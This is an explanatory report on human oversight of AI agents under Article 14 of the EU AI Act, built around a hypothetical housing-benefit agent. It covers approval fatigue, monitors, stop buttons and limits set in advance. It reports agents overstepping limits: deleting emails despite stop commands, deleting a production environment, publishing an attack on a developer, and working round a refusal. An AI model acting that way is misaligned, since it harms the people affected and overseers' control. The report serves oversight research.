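| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
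| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. In the summary, reviewers could read, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but they had to judge for themselves whether this was allowed. The summary seems to have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference from the plain log was uncertain and could be zero. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the plain log. Better displays also made reviewers slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, which in a benefits office means delays for people who have done nothing wrong.

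Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people judged an agent's requests less carefully when it asked less often. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A language model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group wrote four rules in advance, on spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, and chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

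The people with rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. Asking people less often therefore does not guarantee that they will answer more carefully. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause of the lower blocking rate is unclear, but people may have assumed that their own rules had already screened out the worst actions.

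The results differ widely, from 13.6% of bad requests refused in Anthropic's test to 75.8% with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably due to how rare the bad requests were. Half of the requests the volunteers judged were unsafe, and they knew that judging requests was their whole task. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command during a session of other work. People generally miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and a caseworker's day is more like the testers' session than the volunteers' task.

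### Whether awareness of the bias is enough

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. It does not require anyone to reduce or measure the bias, and it does not mention people who dismiss good advice.

The best evidence that awareness helps comes from the Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials were less inclined to use advice selectively because they had just followed a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm. But this is an explanation after the fact, since the experiment did not vary the officials' awareness. The scandal also brought down a government, which made it a stronger reminder than a paragraph in a user manual would be.

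Other results suggest that awareness alone will not achieve much. Knowing about automation bias does not reduce the work of making a correction, and in the experiment with 2,784 people the amount of work made a difference. It also does not restore attention after fifty requests. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and still approved most of the planted commands. In its summary of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the European Commission distinguishes hard interventions, which restrict badly intentioned use, from soft ones, which help people who mean well. A warning about bias is a soft intervention, so it is of no use against an overseer who knows her preferences and is content with them.

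Point (b) is one part of an article that requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively*. Providers could argue that a warning on the screen satisfies point (b), and it might if that point is read in isolation. But a provider whose own tests show that reviewers approve most planted errors could hardly claim that warning them makes their oversight effective. In later work, Ben Green objects more broadly that oversight policies ask for abilities people do not have.

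Awareness of over-reliance would be more useful if it were specific. A caseworker learns more than she would from a general warning that people tend to trust machines if her manager can tell her that she approved four of the last ten planted errors, all involving an outdated register entry.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better warnings and displays will not be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge a proposed step, an overseer needs to know the work, pay attention and understand what the agent is doing. She learned the work by doing it, but now the agent does it instead. The more capable the agent becomes, the less she practises and the less often she has to intervene, so she is least prepared when a difficult case arrives.

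They add that the decline could affect how agents are trained. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired overseer tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count her approval as a success, training will favour agents that produce such summaries, even if no developer intends this. Those summaries will then make the next overseer less attentive still.

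The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the argument implies. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into older kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence compares a caseworker's judgement before and after two years of working with an agent. The decline among Anthropic's testers is good evidence of fatigue, which rest can cure, but not of lasting skill loss. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

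Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines with some caution. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic's usage data lend the objection some support, since experienced users interrupt more often. Whether they interrupt at the right moments is unknown. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues concede that better tools are necessary, but point out that a tired person still has to read the explanations, which can also increase misplaced trust.

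Another objection is that well-aligned systems, which reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that the law requires oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences can produce such systems if the people giving feedback have stopped looking closely.

In a benefits office, the concern about skill is most convincing for new staff. An experienced caseworker has seen enough outdated register entries to distrust them, but someone hired after the office began using the agent may never have assessed a file from scratch, and no display can give them that experience.

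The remedies fall into six groups, and the municipality could try something from each:

- **Friction at the right moment.** Before she sees the agent's draft, the caseworker reads the file and records what she would do. The draft then cannot anchor her judgement, and the office gets a record of how often she and the agent disagree.
- **Fewer and better decisions.** The agent presents related steps together, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and a colleague gives a second opinion on serious cases.
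- **Measuring the oversight itself.** The office plants known errors and counts how many she catches. It also watches for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
- **Practice.** She regularly handles files without the agent, and learns which errors to expect from it.
- **Breaks and rotation.** The office limits how long anyone reviews proposals at a stretch, and moves people between reviewing and other work.
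- **Incentives.** Nobody gains from approving quickly, and the reviewer has no stake in the result.

Mitchell and colleagues do not think that any one of these measures is sufficient, and the full package is untested. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could easily misuse the figures in a performance review. Planted errors are still the most valuable measure, because they directly test whether reviewers catch mistakes, which an approval rate does not show. A benefits office that uses them must ensure that a planted suspension never reaches a real tenant.

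### The review load

At 30 seconds a step, reviewing the housing-benefit agent's 10,000 daily steps would take about 83 hours, enough to keep more than ten caseworkers busy all day. If software filters the steps and sends only 4% to the caseworker, she receives 400 requests, which take 3.3 hours to review.

Suppose that 1% of steps, or 100 a day, are harmful. The filter picks out 80 of them, along with 320 harmless steps, and misses the other 20. The caseworker refuses 60% of the harmful steps she sees, which is 48, and approves the other 32. In total, 52 of the 100 harmful steps go ahead.

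These assumptions are plausible. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, median times ranged from 16 to 39 seconds, and reviewers refused 45% to 76% of unsafe requests. Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach.

If $f$ is the share of harmful steps that the filter sends on and $r$ is the share of these that the reviewer refuses, then the share that goes ahead is

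$$1 - f \times r.$$

With $f = 0.8$ and $r = 0.6$, this gives 0.52. A perfect reviewer would still leave 20 harmful steps, because the filter never shows them to her. If the filter were perfect instead, the reviewer would still miss 40. The table shows what happens when the municipality changes different parts of the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Review time | Harmful steps that go ahead |
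|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter, caseworker reviews every step | 10,000 | 83 h | 40 |
| Filter sends on 4% | 400 | 3.3 h | 52 |
| Same filter, caseworker refuses 76% | 400 | 3.7 h | 39 |
| Better filter, finds 90 harmful steps | 400 | 3.3 h | 46 |
| Second, independent reviewer | 400 | 6.7 h | 33 |
| Filter sends on 12% and finds 95, tired caseworker refuses 40% | 1,200 | 10 h | 62 |
| Filter sends on 4%, caseworker refuses 14% | 400 | 3.3 h | 89 |
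| Filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | 0 h | 20 |

The filter saves 80 hours of work but lets through 12 more harmful steps. Even this comparison is too favorable to full review, because it assumes that ten caseworkers would stay alert all day. Sending the caseworker more requests can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safeguards for the same coding agent. One sends the reviewer five requests, which she reads carefully, while the other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth she is approving out of habit. In the table, a filter that sends on 12% of steps does better than the original only if the caseworker still refuses at least 51% of the harmful ones. She is unlikely to manage that, since the work would take her ten hours a day.

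Improving the requests helps a good deal. If the caseworker refuses as many harmful steps as the volunteers did with the best display, 13 fewer harmful steps go ahead, and the review takes only about 20 minutes longer. At that display's error rate, she would also refuse about 45 harmless steps a day. In theory, a second reviewer helps even more, but only if the two make different mistakes. Two caseworkers who read the same draft, with the same misleading evidence, will often make the same mistake.

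The largest gain comes from letting the filter block steps itself. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands and the testers refused 143, but only 137 were stopped by both. If a person's approval could override the check, the two together would have stopped 13% of the commands. If either could block a command, they would have stopped 90%. The testers did not know what the check had found, and a warning might have made them more careful. In the example, though, four out of five warnings are false alarms, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

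Hossain and colleagues also tested software of this kind, a monitor that tracks which data went into each file so that it can connect a request with earlier steps. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Results from coding may not carry over to benefits, because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous but a suspension based on an outdated job looks like any other suspension. Even in coding, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent going too far, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Software that assesses steps one at a time will also miss any harm that comes from their sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*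 (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore proposes using rules that take account of the whole run to decide when to ask a person and what to show her.

The municipality could divide the work according to the harm a wrong block would cause. If the filter wrongly blocks a suspension, the applicant keeps her rent support for a few more days and the municipality can correct the mistake. If it wrongly blocks a payment, the applicant may be unable to pay her rent. The filter's blocks on suspensions could therefore stand unless the caseworker reopens them, while blocked payments would go to the caseworker at once. The caseworker would review fewer cases, ideally with the register entries open in front of her. This arrangement satisfies Article 14 only if she can still oversee both the filter and the agent. Someone would also have to check the steps that neither she nor the filter stopped.

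The system can also make fewer requests by asking the caseworker to approve a plan for the whole run. Some coding agents already do this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and others let the user edit a proposed step as well as accept or refuse it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 people on live websites. When people supervised through plans, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the ones that did occur. Approving a plan would also have done little for the applicant whose job ended in the spring, because "Check the registers, request missing documents, propose suspension if there is no reply" is a sensible plan. The ability to edit steps might have helped more, because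 the caseworker could have changed the address on the letter.

In all these figures, a refused step counts as harm prevented, which is correct only if the agent accepts the refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on in another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. If the caseworker refuses to let the agent suspend the rent support, the agent might send a new deadline to the same old address, or reduce the payment instead.

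## Stopping, overriding and undoing

If an agent carries on after a refusal, the caseworker needs a way to stop it and undo what it has already done. Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers stopping in point (e), which provides for a halt "in a safe state", and undoing in point (d), which provides for the power to disregard, override or reverse an output.

Stopping, overriding and undoing are simple to provide for a score that nobody has acted on yet. A housing-office clerk who distrusts a rank can ignore it or type in another. The tool stops by itself once it returns the list, and nothing outside the office has changed.

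An agent's step has often taken effect by the time the caseworker sees it. Once a letter is in the post, for example, it is too late for her to disregard or override it. She can only reverse the step's effects, which lie outside the agent, in a payment system, an applicant's letterbox or a landlord's accounts. The agent may also have based later steps on the wrong one, so she has to find and correct those too.

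### Triggers and attention

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the traditional tools will work on agents. An emergency stop, or kill-switch, shuts a system down when a specified event occurs, so somebody has to foresee that event. This will often be impossible for agents that work on their own in new situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier condition, which requires a clearly defined safe state. There may be no such state to return to after an irreversible action.

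The argument about triggers holds for automatic stops. A rule that halts the agent if it tries to delete a register does nothing about an unanswered letter. But point (e) mentions a "stop" button, which a person can press without a predefined list of events. The caseworker might stop the agent because it has just written to an address on a street that the city demolished last year, even though no rule covers demolished streets.

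She can do this only after she notices the street name, so a manual stop depends on her attention rather than on someone having foreseen the problem. Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that Article 14 assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities, since they are supposed to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop.

Automatic triggers can also be less specific than Gardhouse and colleagues imply. A bank can block a card after an unusual number of payments without predicting what a thief will buy. If the housing-benefit agent normally sends about six letters an hour, software could halt it at twenty, whatever the reason. This would catch a fault that makes the agent write to everybody, but it would miss the letter to the applicant whose job ended in the spring, because that letter was one of the usual six.

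Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, add that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward. They argue that it frames oversight mainly as a matter of human attention and neglects the technical infrastructure needed to control agents, such as anomaly detection and automated logging. They are right that a stop button is of little use unless something alerts the overseer when to press it. Their criticism about halting is less fair, because point (e) requires a halt in a safe state, which is hard to build.

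### Thirty-six steps late

Suppose the housing-benefit agent takes one step every five seconds, and the caseworker needs three minutes to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the agent and get the stop to take effect. In that time the agent takes 36 more steps. A file requires about 25 steps, or roughly two minutes, not counting the wait for a reply. The agent has therefore finished the file that alarmed her and started on another.

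In the original example, she would have had even less time. The agent queries the income register at step 4 and sends the letter 25 seconds later, at step 9. It drafts the decision at step 21 and suspends the rent support five seconds after that.

At this pace, 10,000 steps take almost 14 hours. The municipality must either let the agent work into the evening, when the caseworker has gone home, or run several copies side by side. If $c$ copies each take a step every $s$ seconds, and the caseworker reacts after $t$ seconds, the number of steps taken before the stop is

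$$\frac{c \times t}{s}.$$

Two copies would take 72 steps in three minutes, and ten would take 360.

Most of these steps would be harmless. On an ordinary day the agent sends 80 letters and proposes eight suspensions, so 36 average steps contain about 0.3 letters and 0.03 suspensions. A slow reaction does more damage when harmful steps come close together or when a single step affects many people. If the agent's payment tool suspends one person per step and each file has its own run, a late stop lets one or two suspensions through, but if the tool accepts a list of names, the agent could suspend all 400 applicants before the caseworker could react. The calculation also applies only if she is watching, and some faults go unnoticed for weeks.

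### An emergency stop that did not work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted about an accident with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses the record of its work to make room for more, and that this process lost her instruction.

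The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that she stopped it by ending all the processes on the machine.

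Yue noticed the problem within minutes, without a predefined trigger, but her commands had no effect. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply to her post explaining that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, and that she should have repeated it if several tasks were queued. PC Gamer's writer found it strange that she never tried "stop" by itself. He acknowledged that the whole story might be untrue, but offered no evidence against it.

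The agent's developers soon added more stop commands. Version 2026.2.24 accepts "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that", with or without exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases appear in her screenshot, so her accident probably prompted the change. The phrase must still be the entire message. "Stop don't do anything" might still fail, since it is not among the examples in the notes.

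Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on the "shutdown problem", which asks how to design agents that have no reason to prevent people from switching them off. Yue's agent did not recognise her messages as stop commands, and nothing in her account suggests that it was trying to avoid being stopped. This is a much more ordinary fault, and testing can find it. The municipality could ask several caseworkers to stop the agent in a hurry, without first telling them how, and check whether their attempts work. It should repeat the test from a phone and with several files in progress.

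### Which steps can be undone

Stopping the agent prevents further steps but does not undo earlier ones. How much the caseworker can undo depends on the kind of step. The housing-benefit agent's steps fall into three classes.

| Class | Steps | What undoing them involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Putting a file in a category; drafting a decision | Changing the entry back, if nobody has acted on it |
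| Reversible at a cost | Requesting payslips; setting a deadline; suspending a payment well before the rent is due | A second letter, an extension or a corrected payment, plus the applicant's time and worry |
| Irreversible | Sending personal details to an old address; withholding the rent until the tenant loses her home | Apology or compensation, but no return to the earlier situation |

Register queries don't change the register, so there is nothing to undo there, but they leave a trace in the agent's own record. If the caseworker restores the rent support but leaves the note about undeclared wages in the file, the agent may read the note next month and propose the same suspension again. To reverse the output properly, she also has to correct the inference in the note.

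A step can also move from one class to another as time passes. A suspension on the 20th of the month is easy to undo if the rent is due on the 1st. By the 5th the rent is already late, and after two months the landlord may have started eviction proceedings.

Reversal also requires a record of what the agent changed. To restore a suspended payment, a caseworker needs the previous amount, the payment date and the account, so a log entry that reads "payment suspended" is not enough. If the agent overwrote those details, she has to reconstruct them from other sources.

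Some steps that take seconds to carry out can take hours to reverse, as appears to have happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it, and the tool had the same permissions as its operator.

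Amazon rejected this account. It blamed the interruption on misconfigured access controls, which it called user error, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false".

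The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the interruption brief, but its statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon disputes the cause, but an agent's choice and an engineer's excessive permissions can both cause the same outage. Gardhouse and Oueslati overstate the scope by calling it "a 13-hour AWS regional outage", since even the Financial Times' sources described an interruption to one system, not a whole region.

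A stop button would probably have been useless here. Halting an agent after it has deleted an environment may even make matters worse, because the agent was also supposed to recreate that environment. Amazon's remedy was mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so a second person has to agree before anyone makes such a change.

In the other OpenClaw case from February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. A long personal attack on Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the anonymous operator's later explanation. The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication, and described giving "five to ten word replies" with minimal supervision. When the agent reported comments from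 other developers, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

No one can verify the operator, who has an interest in seeming uninvolved. Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human pretended to be an agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologized, which Shambaugh considered half-hearted.

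Activity data in a further post on The Shamblog show that the attack appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. Shambaugh says the operator kept the agent running for six days after publication. The operator could presumably have stopped it at any time, but by their own account they responded to the bad reception only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Even if the operator had halted the agent a minute after publication, someone would still have had to take the post down, and that would not have undone its effect on people who had already read it.

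### A safe state for a benefits office

Switching off the housing-benefit agent is not necessarily safe, whereas a driverless metro train is in a safe state when it stands at a platform with its doors open.

Suppose the municipality lets the agent suspend payments without approval. At step 22 the agent suspends the applicant's rent support. It is due to send her the decision and explain how to object at step 23, and to book a follow-up check by a caseworker at step 24. If the caseworker presses the stop button just after step 22, this does more harm than pressing it ten seconds later, because the payment stays suspended, the applicant receives no notice and nobody has a reason to reopen the file.

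A halt also affects files the agent has partly processed. Applicants who received letters last week will send in payslips, which nobody processes while the agent is off. If another program closes files when a deadline passes, these applicants could lose their benefit even though they replied on time.

The office therefore has to define its safe state in terms of payments and deadlines. It could reasonably decide that payments continue at the last amount a person confirmed, deadlines in unanswered letters are paused, and every unfinished file goes on a list for a caseworker. The stop function has to do this with ordinary software, because the agent is no longer running. It also has to reach every copy of the agent and every program that acts on the agent's results.

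This partly answers the objection that rollback needs a known safe state. A benefits office usually knows what each applicant was receiving before a run began, so it can return to that amount. But if an applicant really did have undeclared wages, the continued payments add to a debt she may have to repay. The municipality has to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving someone without rent money. For most applicants, a debt they can repay in instalments is less dangerous than an eviction, so continued payment is the better default.

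The definition also does not help with irreversible steps. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, so a button that only ends the program arguably falls short. If no safe state can follow a step, the provider has another reason to make the agent ask for approval before taking it. According to adamleonsmith, in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft harmonised standards only partially address human oversight of agents.

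### Delays, staged execution and confirmation

Because reversal is so unreliable, a designer can try to delay a step's effect until someone has had a chance to stop it.

The simplest method is a *delay*. Many email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". The housing-benefit agent could place its letters in a queue that goes out the next morning. If the caseworker took three minutes to react, she could still halt the agent and withdraw all the letters it had written in that time. The queue also shows her the day's letters together, so before any are sent she could count how many go to people born abroad and see whether there are too many.

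A delay helps only if somebody checks the queue and recognises the fault before the delay ends. It would not have helped the applicant whose job ended in the spring unless the caseworker had questioned the register entry or the address overnight. As with the filter's blocks, a delayed payment can harm an applicant more than a delayed suspension. The office should therefore delay steps that take something away from applicants and let payments through immediately, although this makes mistaken payments harder to recover.

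*Staged execution* can mean two things. Within a run, the agent can do all its reading and drafting first and leave the steps with outside effects for the end, when software carries out all of them or none. The suspension and the notice to the applicant would then either both happen or both not happen, even if someone stopped the run. Database engineers have long used this principle for transfers between accounts. Its use in the benefits office is limited, because the agent has to send a letter to find out whether an applicant will answer it.

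Across files, staging means letting the agent work on a few cases before it handles the rest. If a new version processes ten files on its first day, an error can affect at most ten applicants. But a small stage may lack the condition that causes the failure. Yue's agent had worked for weeks on her "toy inbox" but failed on her real one because it was large enough to trigger compaction. A municipality that tests its agent on ten short files could see the same failure when the first 300-page file arrives.

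The third method is to require *confirmation* for irreversible steps. The agent waits for the caseworker, so this method, unlike a stop button, does not depend on her reaction time. The Kiro incident offers limited support for this approach. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but after the incident the company added review by a second person, so it evidently did not consider the default sufficient.

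Confirmation brings back part of the problem that Gardhouse and colleagues raised about triggers, because somebody has to decide beforehand which steps are irreversible. That is easier than foreseeing every way an agent might go wrong, since a provider can check what each of the agent's tools could do that nobody could repair. The resulting list will still contain mistakes. A letter requesting payslips looks harmless, but if it goes to the wrong address, it discloses someone's financial affairs to a stranger. The provider could put every letter on the list to be safe, but then the caseworker would receive 80 more confirmation requests a day and might start approving them out of habit.

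All three methods reduce the time and labour that the agent saves. For the housing-benefit agent, the loss need not be large, because most of its 10,000 daily steps are queries and drafts that need no delay or confirmation. The loss would be greater for an agent that mainly makes payments or sends messages.

Where the confirmation rule is stored also matters. Yue had told her agent to wait for her approval, but this rule existed only as a sentence in its record of the conversation, and compaction removed it. Windows Central reports that the agent afterwards wrote a "hard rule" into its memory to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting, but this was also only a written instruction.

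## Setting limits before the system acts

Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was a limit set in advance, and Baum and colleagues base their main proposal, *anticipatory oversight*, on limits of this kind. They want the person responsible for an agent to do most of her work before and after a run, and to decide beforehand when she must step in during it. If this works, the caseworker could keep control of the housing-benefit agent without judging each of its 10,000 daily steps.

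### Specification, run and inspection

Anticipatory oversight works as a cycle. In the *specification* phase, the overseer writes down the agent's purpose and the limits it must respect, and she can test a draft on simulated cases. The agent then runs within these limits. In the *inspection* phase, she reads what it did, compares this with what she would have wanted, and revises the limits for the next run. She might look at finished runs every evening and at patterns across many runs every few months.

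The written limits cover four things. *Purposes* are the aims the agent should pursue, and which of them comes first if they conflict. *Authorisation boundaries* define which actions, tools, data and recipients are allowed. *Considerations* are the values and commitments that should guide the agent when no specific rule settles a case. *Escalation triggers* are the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person, for example when it is very uncertain or faces an unprecedented situation.

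Baum and colleagues apply this to the research-group lead whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed. She realises only when she inspects the runs that she wants a stricter rule than her institution's, and she adds it to the boundaries.

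Writing a limit down does not make the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues propose combining three ways to hold an agent to its limits. Developers can shape the model so that it responds to the limits, build restrictions into the agent's own software, and put restrictions around it, such as withheld permissions and monitors that halt a run. Yue's limit depended only on the model.

Other researchers, including Singh and Szajnfarber with their "human over the loop", describe much the same position for the overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes in an emergency. The driver has no time to intervene, but she still has some control over what the car does if she can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a consensus paper that followed a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl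 in Germany. According to Baum and colleagues, it treats guardrails set before deployment as a research frontier for systems that nobody can oversee in real time, which is still some way from a method that a municipality can buy. This agreement is not fully independent, because Baum, Langer and Laux are among the consensus paper's twenty authors.

### Control by someone who is not watching

The proposal starts from Sheridan's five supervisory functions. People are already bad at monitoring, and agents make it even less practical, so supervisors have to shift their effort to planning and teaching before the agent acts and to learning afterwards.

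Managers have long worked this way. Baum and colleagues cite the management theorist Peter Drucker, whose ideal manager sets goals and constraints, lets the subordinate do the task, and then assesses the result. But a new caseworker has professional training, picks up the habits of the office, and can tell her manager whether she understands why a rule matters. An overseer can't rely on an agent for any of this, and therefore has to write down much of what a human colleague would have absorbed.

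*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person can control a system without being close to the action in time or space. Control instead requires two conditions, which the paper calls tracking and tracing.

A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software gave good results, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

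The housing-benefit agent could have the same defect. Even if everyone it proposed to suspend last month had undeclared wages, it might have been responding to unanswered letters that happened to involve the same people. The municipality could check by changing only the job's end date in an old file and running the agent again. If the proposal stays the same, the agent is not tracking the reason that matters.

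*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where an earlier decision can make someone responsible for a later event. A driver who could not control the car when it crashed is still responsible because she chose to drink.

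Tracing can fail even if everybody means well. Suppose the software company knows the agent treats old register entries as current, but assumes caseworkers check the dates. The caseworker knows she will have to answer for a wrongful suspension, but assumes the agent checks the dates. Each has only half of the required understanding, so neither meets the condition.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished between near and remote reasons. Near reasons concern the action at hand, such as braking for this pedestrian. Remote reasons are plans, values and commitments, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to near reasons and still ignore remote ones. For the housing-benefit agent, a missed deadline is a near reason, and the benefit's purpose of helping people keep their homes is a remote one. Baum and colleagues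 argue that reviewing individual steps suits near reasons, but that an agent can respond to remote ones only if somebody states them before it starts.

This leaves open whose reasons count. An official might want to save money by discouraging claims, and write limits that the agent follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Baum and colleagues instead follow Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). As they explain his view, the system must track the reasons that actually count for or against an action, not merely those that move the person in charge. They add that many of these reasons come with a person's role. A benefits official has a duty to pay people what they are owed, whether or not she cares to. Their version suits a public office better, although it makes control harder to verify,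 because people must first agree on what the role requires.

### Limits for the housing-benefit agent

The municipality might begin with the limits in the middle column of this table. The last column lists the changes it makes after a failure.

| Content | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay each household what it is entitled to, no more and no less. Put accuracy before speed. | No change |
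| Authorisation boundaries | Read the file and both registers. Write to anyone named in the file. Never change a payment. | Write only to the applicant. Never reveal a claim to anyone else. |
| Considerations | A letter without a reply may not have arrived. Try other contacts before concluding that someone will not cooperate. | Someone who has left a shared home may not want the people there to find her. Do not try other contacts. |
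| Escalation triggers | Ask the caseworker before proposing a suspension or relying on an income entry more than three months old. | Also ask when a letter goes unanswered, or when an applicant left a shared home in the past year. |

The first version would have helped the applicant whose job ended in the spring. The agent would have had to ask the caseworker before relying on the outdated entry it found at step 4. She would have seen the file before the letter went to the old address at step 9, and could have phoned the applicant while the rent support continued.

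Suppose an applicant left a violent husband in March and now rents a flat across the city. The agent finds a discrepancy in her recent wages and writes to ask for payslips. She is away and does not answer. As instructed, the agent then writes to the other contact in her file, her husband. It tells him that the municipality needs documents about her flat, and includes the address.

The agent respected every limit. The income entry was recent, the agent had not yet proposed a suspension, and it was allowed to write to anyone named in the file. The municipality had included the instruction to try other contacts because of the applicant who had moved. That instruction put this applicant in danger because her husband now knows her address, and revising the instruction cannot undo that.

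The revision closes this gap but adds a moderate amount of work for the caseworker. Suppose the agent finds old income entries in 12 files each day, recent separations in 5, and unanswered letters in 8. The caseworker then receives up to 25 requests a day, or about one every 19 minutes. She previously had only eight suspensions to judge, but the requests reach her earlier, when a phone call can still change what happens.

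The way the municipality inspects the runs affects how soon it discovers such a gap. The agent handles 2,000 files a week. If it writes to an estranged partner in two of them and the caseworker reads 20 randomly chosen runs a week, she has about a 2% chance each week of seeing one of those two. She would need about 35 weeks to have an even chance, and by then the agent would have sent some 70 such letters. A list of letter recipients who are not applicants would contain about 40 names a week, since one letter in ten goes unanswered. She could read that list in a few minutes, but she would have to think of asking for it.

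The applicant would probably complain much sooner than that. Baum and colleagues want people affected by an agent to take part in inspecting it, and they acknowledge that these people need recognised standing and the resources to use it. Even then, a complaint reaches the municipality only after somebody has been harmed. Testing the first version on invented files, including some with separated couples, might have revealed the danger before any letter went out.

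### Why the limits stay incomplete

A longer list would not solve the problem completely, because further facts can reverse what a rule seems to require. Baum and colleagues give the example of a researcher's agent that may decline unsolicited requests from the media. This permission lapses if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator, and a fuller version of the rule could not have covered every exception of this kind. As a working assumption, they adopt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. In the housing-benefit example, the name of a second contact provides a way to reach one applicant but endangers another.

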